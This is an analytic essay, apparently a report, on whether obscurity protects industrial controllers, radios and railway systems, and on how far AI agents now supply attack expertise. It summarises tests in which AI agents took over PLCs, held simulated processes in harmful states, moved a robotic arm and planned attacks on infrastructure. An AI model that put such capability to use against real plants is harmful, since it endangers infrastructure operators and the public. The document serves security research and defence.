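Parts of TETRA stayed closed after its algorithms were published. Users with sensitive traffic can add end-to-end encryption on top of the radio network's own, as ETSI had recommended after the 2023 findings. In 2025 Midnight Blue reported on that layer as 2TETRA:2BURST. The Stack reports that one version used AES-128, a respected public cipher, but reduced the effective key from 128 bits to 56, which leaves an attacker about 5 × 10²¹ times fewer keys to try. The researchers also found that TETRA does not authenticate individual messages, so an outsider can insert their own. These weaknesses were in parts of the system around AES that outsiders had not examined, while AES itself was sound.

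Midnight Blue argues that this is a general pattern, and lists secret ciphers in GSM and GPRS mobile phones, satellite phones and cordless phones that all had practical weaknesses. The list leaves out secret ciphers that held up, such as Skipjack, which the US National Security Agency designed in secret and published in 1998. Nobody has found a practical way to break the full version. The agency employs many cryptographers who could check one another's work. Secrecy probably does most harm where the maker is too small, or too constrained by export rules, to review its own design properly.

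### The brakes at the back of the train

American freight trains once carried crew in a caboose at the rear, but a small radio unit has replaced them. It reports the state of the rear of the train to the locomotive and can apply the brakes there on command from the locomotive. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) explains that the messages carry a checksum but no proper authentication. Someone within radio range could therefore send brake commands, which might stop the train suddenly or cause the brakes to fail.

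At least three people found this flaw separately. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that Neil Smith came across it in 2012 while doing research with CISA's predecessor for industrial systems, and learned much later that somebody had already reported it to the Association of American Railroads (AAR) in 2005. Eric Reuter found it again in 2018 and presented it at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. In TechSpot's *US rail industry still exposed to decade-old hacking threat, experts warn*, Smith says that the radio link was easy to identify and that the real challenge was working out what each part of a message meant, which is interface knowledge that one person was able to acquire.

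By Smith's account, the AAR would not accept that the flaw was real without a demonstration on the railway, which it would not authorise. When the *Boston Review* published the story in 2016, the association's head of security, Tom Farmer, called it inaccurate. *Railroad Association Denies Smart Train Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Morris, 2016) reports Farmer as saying that freight railways had never had a derailment caused by a cyberattack and had worked with a national laboratory on security for almost five years. So the railways did allow some outside testing and knew about this flaw, but obscurity seems to have let them treat it as theoretical.

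Smith resubmitted the findings in 2024, and CISA issued its advisory on 10 July 2025. A software update will not solve the problem, because the weakness lies in the protocol that every manufacturer's units share. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says it plans no software fix. The AAR has instead chosen a new radio standard. Ondas (2025), whose subsidiary sells radios for that standard, estimated that railways would have to upgrade more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 rear units, and expected the work to begin in 2026. By March 2026 the date had slipped, and Ondas (2026) expected complete specifications by the end of the year and the first products in 2027, 22 years after the first report.

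The parties still disagree about how much expertise an attack requires. CISA's Chris Butera told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need "deep protocol knowledge", specialised equipment and physical access to rail lines, which makes widespread attacks unlikely. Smith said the hardware costs under $500, and told 404 Media in *Hackers Can Remotely Trigger the Brakes on American Trains* that the necessary knowledge was already online and that "AI could even build it for you". Smith's argument about knowledge is stronger, since Reuter had publicly described the protocol seven years before Butera's statement. Butera is more convincing about physical access. One person with one transmitter can affect only nearby trains, so Smith's claim that an attacker could shut down the entire national railway is hard to believe unless the attacker has a large team.

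CISA knows of no attack that used the flaw. The necessary knowledge was so easy to get after 2018 that scarce expertise can't explain much of the lack of known attacks, and lack of motive probably explains more. Events in Poland fit that reading. In 2023, SecurityWeek reports, attackers disrupted 20 trains there by broadcasting a radio signal that makes trains stop. The signal was unprotected and known to outsiders, so the attackers needed almost no expertise. Poland was a main supply route to Ukraine during the war, which evidently gave someone a motive to disrupt its trains.

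### Insecure by design

The card, the radio and the brake unit are single products, but two surveys of industrial controllers suggest that their failures were not just bad luck. In January 2012 Digital Bond, a small American control-systems consultancy, presented the results of Project Basecamp, in which about half a dozen volunteers had tested six widely used controllers. They found hidden accounts, commands that anyone on the network could issue without logging in, and devices that crashed when sent malformed messages.

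Dale Peterson, the founder of Digital Bond, popularised the phrase "insecure by design" for products that work exactly as their designers intended, but for anyone who asks. An ordinary vulnerability, by contrast, is a mistake that the vendor can correct. A PLC that stops a pump for any sender has no bug to fix, so its owner has to replace it or shield it from the network. The vendor's own manual may give an attacker the format of its messages. Researchers have found some of the same gaps in satellite firmware.

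The Basecamp team published testing tools along with its findings because polite warnings had achieved little. Peterson hoped the tools would have the same effect as Firesheep, a 2010 browser add-on that let anyone take over strangers' accounts on open Wi-Fi. The big websites encrypted their traffic soon after it appeared. Controller makers moved much more slowly, because they have to persuade thousands of plants to replace working equipment, whereas websites could change their own servers in weeks.

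Ten years later Forescout, which sells tools for finding and monitoring devices on networks, repeated the exercise on a larger scale in a project called OT:ICEFALL. In June 2022 it published 56 vulnerabilities in products from ten vendors. They fell into four classes: engineering protocols without authentication, weak cryptography or broken login schemes, insecure firmware updates, and built-in functions that let a remote user run code. The total depends on what counts as a vulnerability, because for years vendors and researchers had not given official identifiers to missing authentication, on the grounds that the product was working as intended. Forescout also found that 74% of the affected product families held some kind of security certification. Many owners had therefore bought certified products, as a careful buyer should, and still did not learn that a control was missing or broken.

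OT:ICEFALL also reports how long the work took: between one day and two person-weeks for a single proprietary protocol, and five to six person-months for a complex system with several. At an assumed $100 an hour, a single protocol costs between $800 and $8,000, and a complex system about $80,000 to $100,000. The invented waterworks with a $50,000 prize becomes worth attacking once learning costs less than $8,000. If these times are typical, a proprietary protocol alone would not protect the waterworks, although an attacker would still have to pay for whatever else the attack required.

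### What a delay is worth

Supporters of obscurity can reply that a delay of ten or twenty years is valuable even if the secret comes out in the end. Whether it is depends on who learns first. A system is exposed from the day attackers understand it until the day its owners have finished repairing or retiring it. If attackers learn in year A, owners learn in year B and repair takes R years, then

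exposure = B + R − A

with no exposure at all if A comes later than the end of the repair or of the system's service life. Take an invented system that will be in service for thirty years and takes ten years to repair.

| Design | Attackers learn | Owners learn | Repair finished | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Year 2 | Year 2 | Year 12 | 10 |
| Obscure, attackers ahead of owners | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 30 | 15 |
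| Obscure, attackers never learn in time | After year 30 | Never | Not needed | 0 |

Obscurity is the best choice in the last row and the worst in the middle one. Delaying attackers and defenders equally gains nothing, because it only postpones the period of exposure. The model also understates the benefit of open designs, since reviewers may find the flaw before anyone installs the system, as ETSI now hopes they will.

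The real cases look more like the middle row, but the evidence is incomplete. Researchers and owners can date B, while A is usually unknown. Someone who decrypts police radio only listens and leaves no trace, so the absence of reported attacks on TETRA is very weak evidence of when the first hostile service understood it. By contrast, a train that stopped for no apparent reason would attract attention, so for the end-of-train link, A may still lie in the future.

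### The reply that these cases needed rare people

The same cases can also support the opposite conclusion, that scarce expertise was a strong defence until exceptional people overcame it. Crypto-1 held for more than ten years and TETRA for 28, and the people who broke them were specialists. The pool of such specialists looks small, since Jos Wetzels of Midnight Blue, which broke TETRA, also worked on OT:ICEFALL. If any competent person could have done the work, somebody would probably have published it much sooner.

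Critics of obscurity answer that enough people always had the ability to break these systems, but few had tried. TETRA went unstudied until a foundation funded a study, which needed only three people. Academic researchers had little reason to spend a year on a system whose algorithms they could not legally see, and they might be sued for it. The end-of-train link is good evidence for this answer, because individuals working separately reached the same result three times in 13 years. The times reported in OT:ICEFALL also support it, because they are short for anyone determined.

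However, the two person-weeks were the work of practised people who had already spent years learning to read machine code and to recognise how protocols are usually built. An activist who starts from nothing has to acquire that skill first, which costs many times more than $8,000. Both sides are therefore partly right about interface and implementation knowledge, because learning a particular system cost little once someone had the expensive general skill of taking unfamiliar systems apart. That would explain why state agencies and lone activists have such different records, even if no particular protocol was hard.

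The evidence is also biased, because researchers choose targets they expect to break and rarely write up their failures. Nobody knows how many teams have given up on a controller. The published work shows that small teams can break many closed systems, but not what share of closed systems they could break.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns process knowledge, such as how a refinery behaves when a valve closes at the wrong moment. The attacks on the Mifare card, the police radio and the train did not require it, because a cloned card opens the door, decrypting a call reveals what was said, and a brake command stops the train. Project Basecamp and OT:ICEFALL showed that controllers would accept commands from unauthorised users, but testing the controllers did not require working out which command would damage a particular plant. This history is therefore strong evidence against unfamiliar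 protocols as a defence, but much weaker evidence against the claim that ignorance of the physical process kept attackers from doing worse.

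## Two views of what AI changes

AI agents are language models that use tools, see the results and choose their next step with little human help. They may now supply the general skill of taking unfamiliar systems apart to people who never spent years learning it. Specialists broadly agree that agents make industrial and space systems easier to study, but disagree about whether this removes what was holding attackers back.

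### Expertise by the hour

On the first view, AI gives anyone quick access to expertise that used to take years to acquire. Much of the work was reading. In Pultarova's *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, Andrzej Olchawa of VisionSpace, a company that sells software and security services to the space industry, says that making sense of a spacecraft's commands and telemetry once meant studying "thousands of technical pages". Today a newcomer can have a model read the documents and write the software that decodes the messages. Harry Thomas, a founder of the industrial security company Frenos, makes a similar point about factories and utilities in Alspach (2026), *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*. Attackers can now get from a model what they might once have had to learn from an engineer who knew the system.

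Models also apply knowledge of one vendor's system to another's. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *PLCBench* that the same pump command may be a named variable on one PLC and a numbered memory location on the next. A person who has learned one vendor's equipment has to learn the next vendor's names and conventions almost from scratch. A model trained on many vendors' manuals already has the general concept of a pump command and only needs to find the local name.

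Attackers have to use trial and error for whatever the documents don't cover. An AI agent can send a request, read the error, revise its guess and try again, perhaps a hundred times. People find this tedious, but Thomas told Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, that "AI doesn't have the problem with patience". Repeated attempts are less useful on a live plant, where unexpected traffic can disrupt the equipment.

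The last part of the argument is about the cost of attacking another obscure target. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, a security consultancy, told Alspach that an attack may now be worth preparing even if it works only once, against one organisation, because the preparation costs "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". The figure is rhetorical, but the hypothetical waterworks show why lower preparation costs matter. Suppose an attacker targets ten of them and expects $8,000 from each before learning costs. The attacker must learn the controller once and the pumps and tanks at every site.

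| What AI makes cheaper | Learning the controller, once | Learning the plant, each site | Expected result over ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $80,000 | $20,000 | −$200,000 |
| The controller only | $8,000 | $20,000 | −$128,000 |
| The controller and the plant | $8,000 | $2,000 | +$52,000 |

Even if the controller becomes ten times easier to learn, these attacks are worthwhile only if the plant also becomes easy to learn. The two sides disagree mostly about whether that will happen.

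Zhou and colleagues have gone furthest in testing it. They gave agents network access to real PLCs running simulated processes, without telling them the protocol or what each memory location controlled, and the agents held the process in a harmful state in about three runs out of ten. Zhou and colleagues describe the difficulty of getting a vendor's interface to work, which is a barrier of expertise, as "friction rather than a durable security boundary". They think capable agents can increasingly recover knowledge of the target too, by interacting with it. However, each agent was given a description of the process and could watch its state, and a real outsider would have to get that description and access.

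Samuel Linares of the consultancy Accenture makes the strongest claim, telling Alspach that even someone who knows nothing about operational technology (OT) can now use models to do very dangerous things. Linares, Thomas and Wieczorek all work for firms that sell protection, and Frenos's own test gave more uneven results. According to Sabin, Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, but three others that Frenos also considered frontier models managed between 18% and 32%. The best American open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, managed 5%. Frenos did not name the models and tested only their ability to plan attacks, but the results suggest that how easily an attacker can get expert help depends heavily on which model they can use.

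### More visible, but nothing new

Dragos is the best-known proponent of the second view. The company argues in *AI in the Breach* that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" but make industrial systems more visible to intruders already inside an office network. Dragos had just helped investigate the unsuccessful intrusion at a Mexican water utility.

Many intruders reach industrial systems by accident and may not recognise them. A thief looking for customer records may come across a server that monitors pumps, not know what it is, and move on. An AI model can explain what the server is and why it might be valuable. On this view, AI leads more people to try to attack a plant, but they still have to get in through an exposed device, a weak password or a poorly separated network. Those weaknesses were enough to let attackers in before AI, and owners already know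 how to fix them.

Doc McConnell of Finite State, a device security company, takes much the same position. McConnell, a former branch chief at CISA, told Alspach that AI lets attackers increase the volume and pace of "run-of-the-mill attacks", and that most attacks on industrial systems have not needed anything novel. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because crude attacks also become profitable sooner when expertise costs less. If learning the controller at the invented waterworks costs $8,000 instead of $80,000, the crude attack, which just stops whatever the controller runs, becomes profitable at the third site instead of the twenty-seventh.

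Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at Dragos, is sceptical for a different reason, arguing that models cannot yet do the hard part. His example in Dragos' *ZionSiphon* is a broken piece of malware aimed at Israeli desalination plants. Dragos believes somebody generated it with a language model. The program looks for software and files that would identify a desalination plant, but their names are fictional, probably invented by the model. A model that has never seen a particular plant can only guess at such details, and a file path has to be exact. Wylie estimates that a working version would take months of research on the specific victim, and probably an intrusion to collect the information.

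Wylie also tried building such malware. In posts about the project, Wylie (2026) described "a couple months arguing with Claude and Copilot" to make variants of FrostyGoop, industrial malware that Dragos had reported on in 2024. IIoT World, a trade site that used some AI tools to cover Wylie's talk, said the assistants sped up the work but did not lower the expertise barrier, because someone still had to build a test system and understand the target. The assistants had trouble with DNP3, a protocol common in electricity and water networks. DNP3 is a published standard, although IIoT World calls it proprietary, so a lack of documentation is unlikely to be the reason.

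One expert's project is weak evidence of what a novice can do. Wylie used the assistants available in late 2025, and wondered beforehand whether any failure would be due to the tools or the user. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested some months later worked largely on their own and sometimes produced a physical effect, although on simulated processes.

McConnell's argument and Wylie's have different implications as AI models improve. If attackers never needed much expertise, better models change little except the number of attacks. If attackers do need expertise and models fail to provide it, that is reassuring only until models improve. Dragos seems to accept that this reassurance is temporary. In its account of the Mexican case, it says that attackers need less skill and knowledge of OT as models get better at interpreting industrial protocols, and it describes autonomous AI attacks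 on infrastructure as unseen so far, not impossible.

Dale Peterson of Digital Bond thinks each side tends to ignore a fact. In *The OT Cyber Incident and Threat Dichotomy* (2026), Peterson estimates that cyber incidents, excluding ransomware on office computers, account for less than 1% of all OT outages and related losses. By that estimate, even ten times as many would account for less than a tenth of the total. But Peterson also thinks a skilled and motivated attacker could cause a catastrophe at many sites in almost every sector. Past outages are weak evidence about that risk, particularly if AI makes skilled attackers more common.

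### One test, two readings

A laboratory test from October 2026 can support both views. Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, built a stand-in for a manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that the testers told frontier models which parts of the network were in scope but gave them no engineering documents or OT guidance. The models met all eight goals, and in the last test they took control of the arm and moved it. One run got from the perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

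Dragos could point out that the models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done, while Thomas and Wieczorek could point out that a single run did work that used to take several specialists days. Both are right, and choosing between the two views depends on whether those specialists' time was ever what limited attackers, which the test cannot show. Moving an arm also takes far less process knowledge than causing a chosen accident in a refinery. The test does show that a model can supply the interface knowledge for an ordinary mix of industrial equipment without coaching.

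### Where the views part

Five questions, or cruxes, separate the two sides. The answer to each should move a reasonable person from one view towards the other.

#### Can a model learn a plant from outside?

This matters most because the ten-waterworks calculation depends on it. The first view would be much stronger if agents with only network access could work out an unfamiliar process and produce a chosen effect on it. The second would be stronger if agents failed once testers withheld the process description and the live readings, or put trained operators in the control room. Zhou and colleagues found that agents succeeded more often with richer readings, so an attacker's information still matters. If attackers have to steal files from inside a plant to learn how it behaves, as the groups that Dragos tracks do, that requirement still limits them, though a model could make the files much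 easier to interpret.

#### Can a model read undocumented firmware?

Forescout, the company behind OT:ICEFALL, used Claude to adapt an attack on a known flaw in one PLC to another model from the same maker. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that the experiment ended with the device permanently disabled. Hundreds of dollars is far more than Wieczorek's three dollars but still cheap compared with a specialist's time, and a saboteur might not mind disabling the device.

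The task is easier when experts are in charge and start from a known flaw. The first view would be much stronger if novices could use models to find new flaws in the machine code of unusual processors. McConnell could reply that such progress would mainly threaten owners who have already added protection, since unprotected controllers accept commands from any sender.

#### Do real attackers depend on it?

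In August 2026 CISA, the FBI and other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against a widely used family of PLCs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). This shows that attackers use AI, but not that they need it, because people were attacking exposed controllers long before they had AI to help. Better evidence for the first view would be a group with no industrial background damaging a specific process, or attacks on rare equipment that nobody had bothered with. If AI-assisted intruders keep getting in through the same exposed devices and stopping short of the controls, Dragos is right about the present. Investigators can seldom tell which view fits a particular attack. They could in the Mexican case because the security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's own material.

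#### Does it reach space systems?

Clémence Poirier, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, told Pultarova that there was no known AI-enabled attack on space systems, although a Russian state group had used language models to research satellite communications. Kristjan Keskküla of CR14, an Estonian cybersecurity centre that runs space exercises, thought an AI-led attack could cause havoc in orbit within as little as two years. The first view would be stronger if AI agents working from public documents could command a realistic copy of a spacecraft they had never seen. The relevant evidence for the second view is how often such an attack stalls because the attacker lacks a transmitter, access to the ground network or knowledge of the particular spacecraft.

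#### Can defenders replace the barrier first?

Easier access to expertise also helps defenders. Wieczorek points out that there may be only 12 examples of some system in the world, too few for anyone to build a security product around, and that AI agents now make it feasible to tailor protection to them.

Whether defenders can act before attackers do depends partly on their access to AI models. In May 2026 suppliers of industrial equipment were annoyed that Anthropic had left them out of the early release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). It also depends on how long a plant can run manually during repairs. An industry coalition's report, covered in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), cites a SANS survey in which only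 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

If AI-assisted attackers mostly rely on default passwords and exposed devices, owners can stop many of them in weeks without replacing any machinery. At Booz Allen, though, firewalls and network divisions only slowed the models, which often found another route. If that happens in real plants too, owners will need controllers that check who is sending a command, and plants replace controllers slowly.

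## Can AI models learn an unfamiliar industrial plant?

AI agents built on the strongest models can usually work out how to communicate with an industrial controller they know nothing about. When they also have a description of the process and live readings from it, they can often drive the process into a harmful state and keep it there. How well they do without that help is much less clear, because most published tests supplied it. The most detailed evidence comes from PLCBench, an August 2026 experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Its scoring separates failures to learn the controller's interface from failures to master the process it controls.

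### Inside PLCBench

Zhou and colleagues connected four commercial PLCs, each from a different maker, to computers that simulated a physical process such as a tank filling or a vessel heating up. The computer sent sensor readings to the PLC, which ran its control program and returned commands for the pumps and heaters, and the simulation changed accordingly. The controllers and their network traffic were real. The four simulated processes ranged from a single tank to a set of four tanks that affect one another.

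Five models each tried every pairing of four PLCs and four processes three times, for a total of 240 runs. The agent began with the PLC's network address, a description of the process, the harmful state it had to bring about, and a tool that reported the state of the process. It could write and run programs and use public software for several industrial protocols. It had 100 actions and one hour to work out the protocol, the memory layout and what the control program did.

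The researchers checked each pairing in advance so that they would not blame a model for a broken set-up. They ran the process for an hour with no agent, and it did not enter the harmful state. Then they ran a script written with full knowledge of the set-up, which did cause the harmful state. They scored each run using recordings of the network traffic and the simulation's own log, and ignored the agent's own claims. The harmful state had to last for a run to count as a success.

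| What the agent achieved | Runs out of 240 | Runs lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Found the service through which the PLC communicates | 191 | 49 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 | 49 |
| Changed some value | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that the process depends on | 137 | 4 |
| Pushed the process into an abnormal state | 115 | 22 |
| Held the harmful state long enough to count | 75 | 40 |

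Ninety-eight runs ended before the agent had read any data, so a lack of interface knowledge stopped them. In another 62, the agent changed something that mattered but never held the process in the harmful state. It could communicate with the PLC but could not control the process well enough.

Only five runs failed between reading data and changing a relevant value, because Zhou and colleagues set up the PLCs to accept correctly formatted changes from anyone, as many PLCs in real plants do. A PLC that checked for a key would have stopped most agents at this point, but the experiment did not include one.

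### The gap between models

The overall success rate of 31.3% is an average over models that performed very differently.

| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | Pairings with at least one success, out of 16 | Pairings with three successes in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

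OpenAI's GPT 5.5 produced just over half of all the successes, typically needing 38 actions in a successful run. Some of the gap between it and the other models may reflect willingness more than ability, because Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failed runs. Stronger models have also come out since, so 38 out of 48 is better read as a minimum for what the best models can do in this set-up.

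How much an attacker gains by retrying a failed run depends on why it failed. GPT 5.5 failed in about 21% of its runs. If those failures were random, all three runs on the same pairing would fail less than 1% of the time (0.208³ ≈ 0.009), and the model should succeed at least once in practically every pairing, as it did. By the same calculation, Kimi K2.7 should have succeeded at least once in about seven pairings and all three times in almost none. It succeeded in only four pairings, but in two of them it succeeded every time. Kimi could handle a few pairings and not the rest, so running it again would have helped an attacker little.

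### Learning the interface

Two of the four PLCs account for nearly all the runs that interface knowledge stopped. The letters in this table stand for the PLCs.

| PLC | Runs that found its service, out of 60 | Runs that read data, out of 60 | Successes by GPT 5.5, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| B | 59 | 58 | 11 |
| C | 60 | 12 | 9 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 6 |

The agents had little trouble with PLCs A and B. Every agent found C's service, but 48 runs never got valid data from it, and in 40 of those the agent used up all 100 actions. D's service was hard to find, but every agent that found it went on to read data. Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read data from C or D, and the other three models failed in all 72 of their runs on those two PLCs.

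An unusual interface worked as an expertise barrier against three of the five models. It was much weaker against GPT 5.5, which read data from C in nine of twelve runs and from D in seven. An owner who relies on such an interface is relying on attackers to use a weaker model, which the owner cannot influence.

The experiment cannot show why C and D were hard. Each protocol ran on only one PLC, so the protocol, the set-up each device required and the quality of the public software for it all varied together. Zhou and colleagues removed this variation by repeating the experiment on a software PLC that used one common protocol for all four processes. All 60 of these runs changed a value that the process depends on, compared with 57% of the runs on the physical PLCs.

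The shared protocol raised the overall success rate from 31% to 50%, entirely because more agents got past the interface. Among runs that changed a relevant value, 50% succeeded on the software PLC and 55% on the physical ones, so the easier interface did not make the process easier to control.

#### Borrowed tools

A study of electrical substations found a similar effect. Substations change the voltage of electricity and connect parts of the grid, and in a digital substation the circuit breakers and protective relays exchange messages over a network. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) gave five models 81 substation tasks. Thirty involved configuration files, 30 involved recorded network traffic, and 21 required the agent to work with a live device, for example by switching a breaker. The table gives each model's average score.

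| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live device, ordinary tools | Live device, specialised tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 85% | 60% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 77% | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | 47% | 23% | 40% | 57% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86% | 75% | 31% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 | 81% | 90% | 26% | 82% |

With ordinary tools, four of the five models did much better at reading files than at working with a device. They knew the standard's vocabulary and could find out what a device contained, but they often tried to change read-only values. Keppler and colleagues then supplied tools that turned each protocol operation into a simple function, and every model improved. Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download, gained the most and scored well above what GPT-5.1 had scored without the tools.

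Someone who understood the protocols had to write these tools, so CritBench partly measures what its makers knew. The models' weakness without the tools shows that this expertise still mattered. But once a tool is written, an attacker with an ordinary model can use it without consulting a specialist. In PLCBench, GPT 5.5 did not need such tools and built what it needed from public software.

CritBench is a narrower test than PLCBench in one respect. Its live device was a program that ran real protocol code, with no simulated grid behind it. An agent succeeded when the program recorded the right change, and never needed to know what opening a breaker would do. Operators plan grids to survive the loss of any one major component, so someone who has learned to switch a breaker may still be far from able to cause a blackout.

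The models' strength with files fits the result of a 48-hour contest that Dragos ran in October 2025, with 34 challenges and more than 1,000 teams. Alias Robotics entered its own AI agent, and its staff reported the result in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025). The agent solved 32 challenges and came sixth, although the company paused it halfway through. It held first place for a while around the seventh hour and reached 10,000 points sooner than any other leading team.

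People fetched the challenges for the agent, submitted its answers, gave it occasional guidance and took every official hint available. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also chose to stop after 24 hours, so the ranking is little evidence of how far the agent might have got. More importantly, the challenges mostly involved examining event logs, recorded traffic and suspicious programs, as analysts do after an incident, and none required the agent to control a running process. The three best human teams each solved one more challenge than the agent did, a difficult piece of program analysis worth 1,000 points.

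### Code for the wrong controller

A model can know a lot about industrial equipment and still get the particular device wrong. Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026), in *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, examined 883 programs that language models had written for an earlier study of attacks on PLCs. Each program was labeled with the vendor of its intended PLC. The researchers compared that label with the software libraries the program loaded, since many industrial libraries work with only one vendor's equipment.

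In 180 programs (20.4%), at least one library did not match the vendor on the label. Some of these programs named more than one vendor, which made the intended target ambiguous, and excluding them lowers the figure to 16.3%. Counting only programs that also use the mismatched library to communicate, rather than just load it, lowers it to 14.2%, which Rashid and colleagues treat as their main result.

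Among the flagged programs that the researchers checked for invented names, 96.6% used only real libraries and functions, so that check would not have caught the mistake. A PLC engineer would probably notice it at a glance, but a beginner would see a tidy program and not know why the PLC didn't respond. This is slight evidence that a model helps people more when they already know the field.

However, a mismatch does not prove that a program would fail. Rashid and colleagues read the code without running it, and point out that a gateway between the program and the PLC might translate between them, or the label might be wrong. The study also does not show that models make this mistake more often than people. None of the 28 comparable human-written programs contained a mismatch, but with so few programs, the true human rate could be as high as about 12%.

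The error also matters less to an agent than to someone who asks for a program once. An agent can run its code, see that nothing comes back and try another library. If each attempt had an independent 14.2% chance of using the wrong one, three in a row would all be wrong only about 0.3% of the time. The runs on PLC C are a reason not to take that estimate literally. Agents there had up to 100 actions to correct themselves, and three of the models never did. Trial and error seems to help a model much more when it already has roughly the right idea.

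### Learning the process

Once an agent can change the right values, it has to work out what to set them to. In PLCBench, this step was harder for more complex processes. Of the runs that changed a relevant value, 74% succeeded with the single tank, 56% with each of the two processes that involved heating, and 33% with the four linked tanks, where an action meant for one tank disturbs the others.

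In 40 of the 62 runs that fell short at this stage, the agent pushed the process into an abnormal state but could not achieve the full goal and hold it. The PLC's own program was still running and kept correcting the process, counteracting the agent's changes.

The 62 process failures are weak evidence that process knowledge still protects plants, because 60 of them came from the four weaker models. GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 runs and succeeded in 38 of them, while the other four models changed one in 97 runs and succeeded in 37. GPT 5.5 failed eight runs because of the interface and only two because of the process. Most specialists in industrial security would expect the opposite, since they usually regard the process as harder to learn.

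For the ten invented waterworks, the cost of learning each site decided whether an attack was worthwhile. The PLCBench runs lasted about half an hour on average, and if a model can learn a plant that quickly, that cost nearly disappears. Whether the runs show that a model can do this depends on how much the agents had to learn for themselves.

#### How much the readings helped

Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the runs with richer data about the plant to test how much the extra information helped. They used PLCs A and B, where the interface had not been a problem, and the three harder processes. The agents now saw more measurements from inside the process, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent events. They still had no information about the PLC's memory or its control program.

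With the extra data, the number of runs that reached the stage of changing a relevant value rose only from 86 to 89. But the number of those runs that succeeded rose from 38 to 57, raising the success rate at this stage from 44.2% to 64.0%. At least 18 of the 19 extra successes must have come from the four weaker models, because GPT 5.5 had failed only once on PLCs A and B in the whole experiment. Good information about a plant thus made up for part of what those models lacked in ability.

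That helps explain why intruders steal configuration files and alarm data, as Dragos says several groups now do. It also supports Zhou and colleagues' recommendation that owners separate detailed views of the process from the power to change it, so that someone who gains access to the readings does not automatically gain control. Plants often give both to the same account or connection.

#### What the agents did not have to learn

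A real outsider would not start with the description and live readings that the agents had. The experiment with richer data shows that information matters a lot at this stage, so without both the agents would presumably do worse, perhaps much worse. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and the size of the effect is probably the most important unknown here.

The processes were also simple, and at least one was well known. Control engineers have been writing about the four linked tanks, a laboratory rig, since at least 2000, so the equations may well have been in a model's training data. No textbook describes the pipework of a particular refinery, so a model would have to learn it from the plant itself or from documents that it or its user had obtained.

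Zhou and colleagues' simulations left out operators and plant-wide safety systems, which help defend real plants. An operator who sees an odd reading can take over by hand, and many hazardous plants have separate safety controllers of the kind that attackers targeted in Saudi Arabia in 2017. The researchers did not study damage to equipment, and they used simplified equations, whereas real valves may stick and real sensors may drift. An agent's small experiments could alarm control-room staff, although Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already carry out reconnaissance without necessarily setting off alerts.

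The test was in some ways harder than a real attack. A real attacker would not have to stop after 100 actions or an hour, and could have people work alongside the model. PLCBench also let agents read and change values but not reprogram the PLC. These differences probably help an attacker most with the interface and least with a live process, where time and practice are harder to get.

### Planning an attack

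The security company Frenos ran nearly 17,000 planning tests, according to Sabin, which is more than the headline figures suggest. In 2,520 of them, a model had to assemble a complete plan.

The results for open-weight models may matter more in the long run, because nobody can recall a model that attackers have already downloaded, whereas the maker of a hosted model can refuse suspicious requests or close an account. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, far more often than the best American one, and did better than three models that Frenos considered frontier models. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that the company had used a relatively simple set-up and that a better one might have raised the scores, as the specialised tools did in CritBench.

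Still, the three best models' 90% success rate was for writing plans, and much can go wrong afterwards. In PLCBench, 116 of the 191 runs that found a PLC's service failed at a later step. By November Thomas was telling Alspach that "security through obscurity is definitely not something we can hide behind anymore". The Frenos tests support that claim for general knowledge of industrial systems, at least against an attacker with one of the best models. They cannot support it for the layout of a particular plant, because the testers gave the models the information that obscurity would have hidden.

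### Getting to the controllers

PLCBench and CritBench placed their agents next to the equipment, but an intruder normally has to get there through an office network. To measure the whole route, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a practice network with seven steps, the last of which is an attack on an industrial control system. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent of them averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

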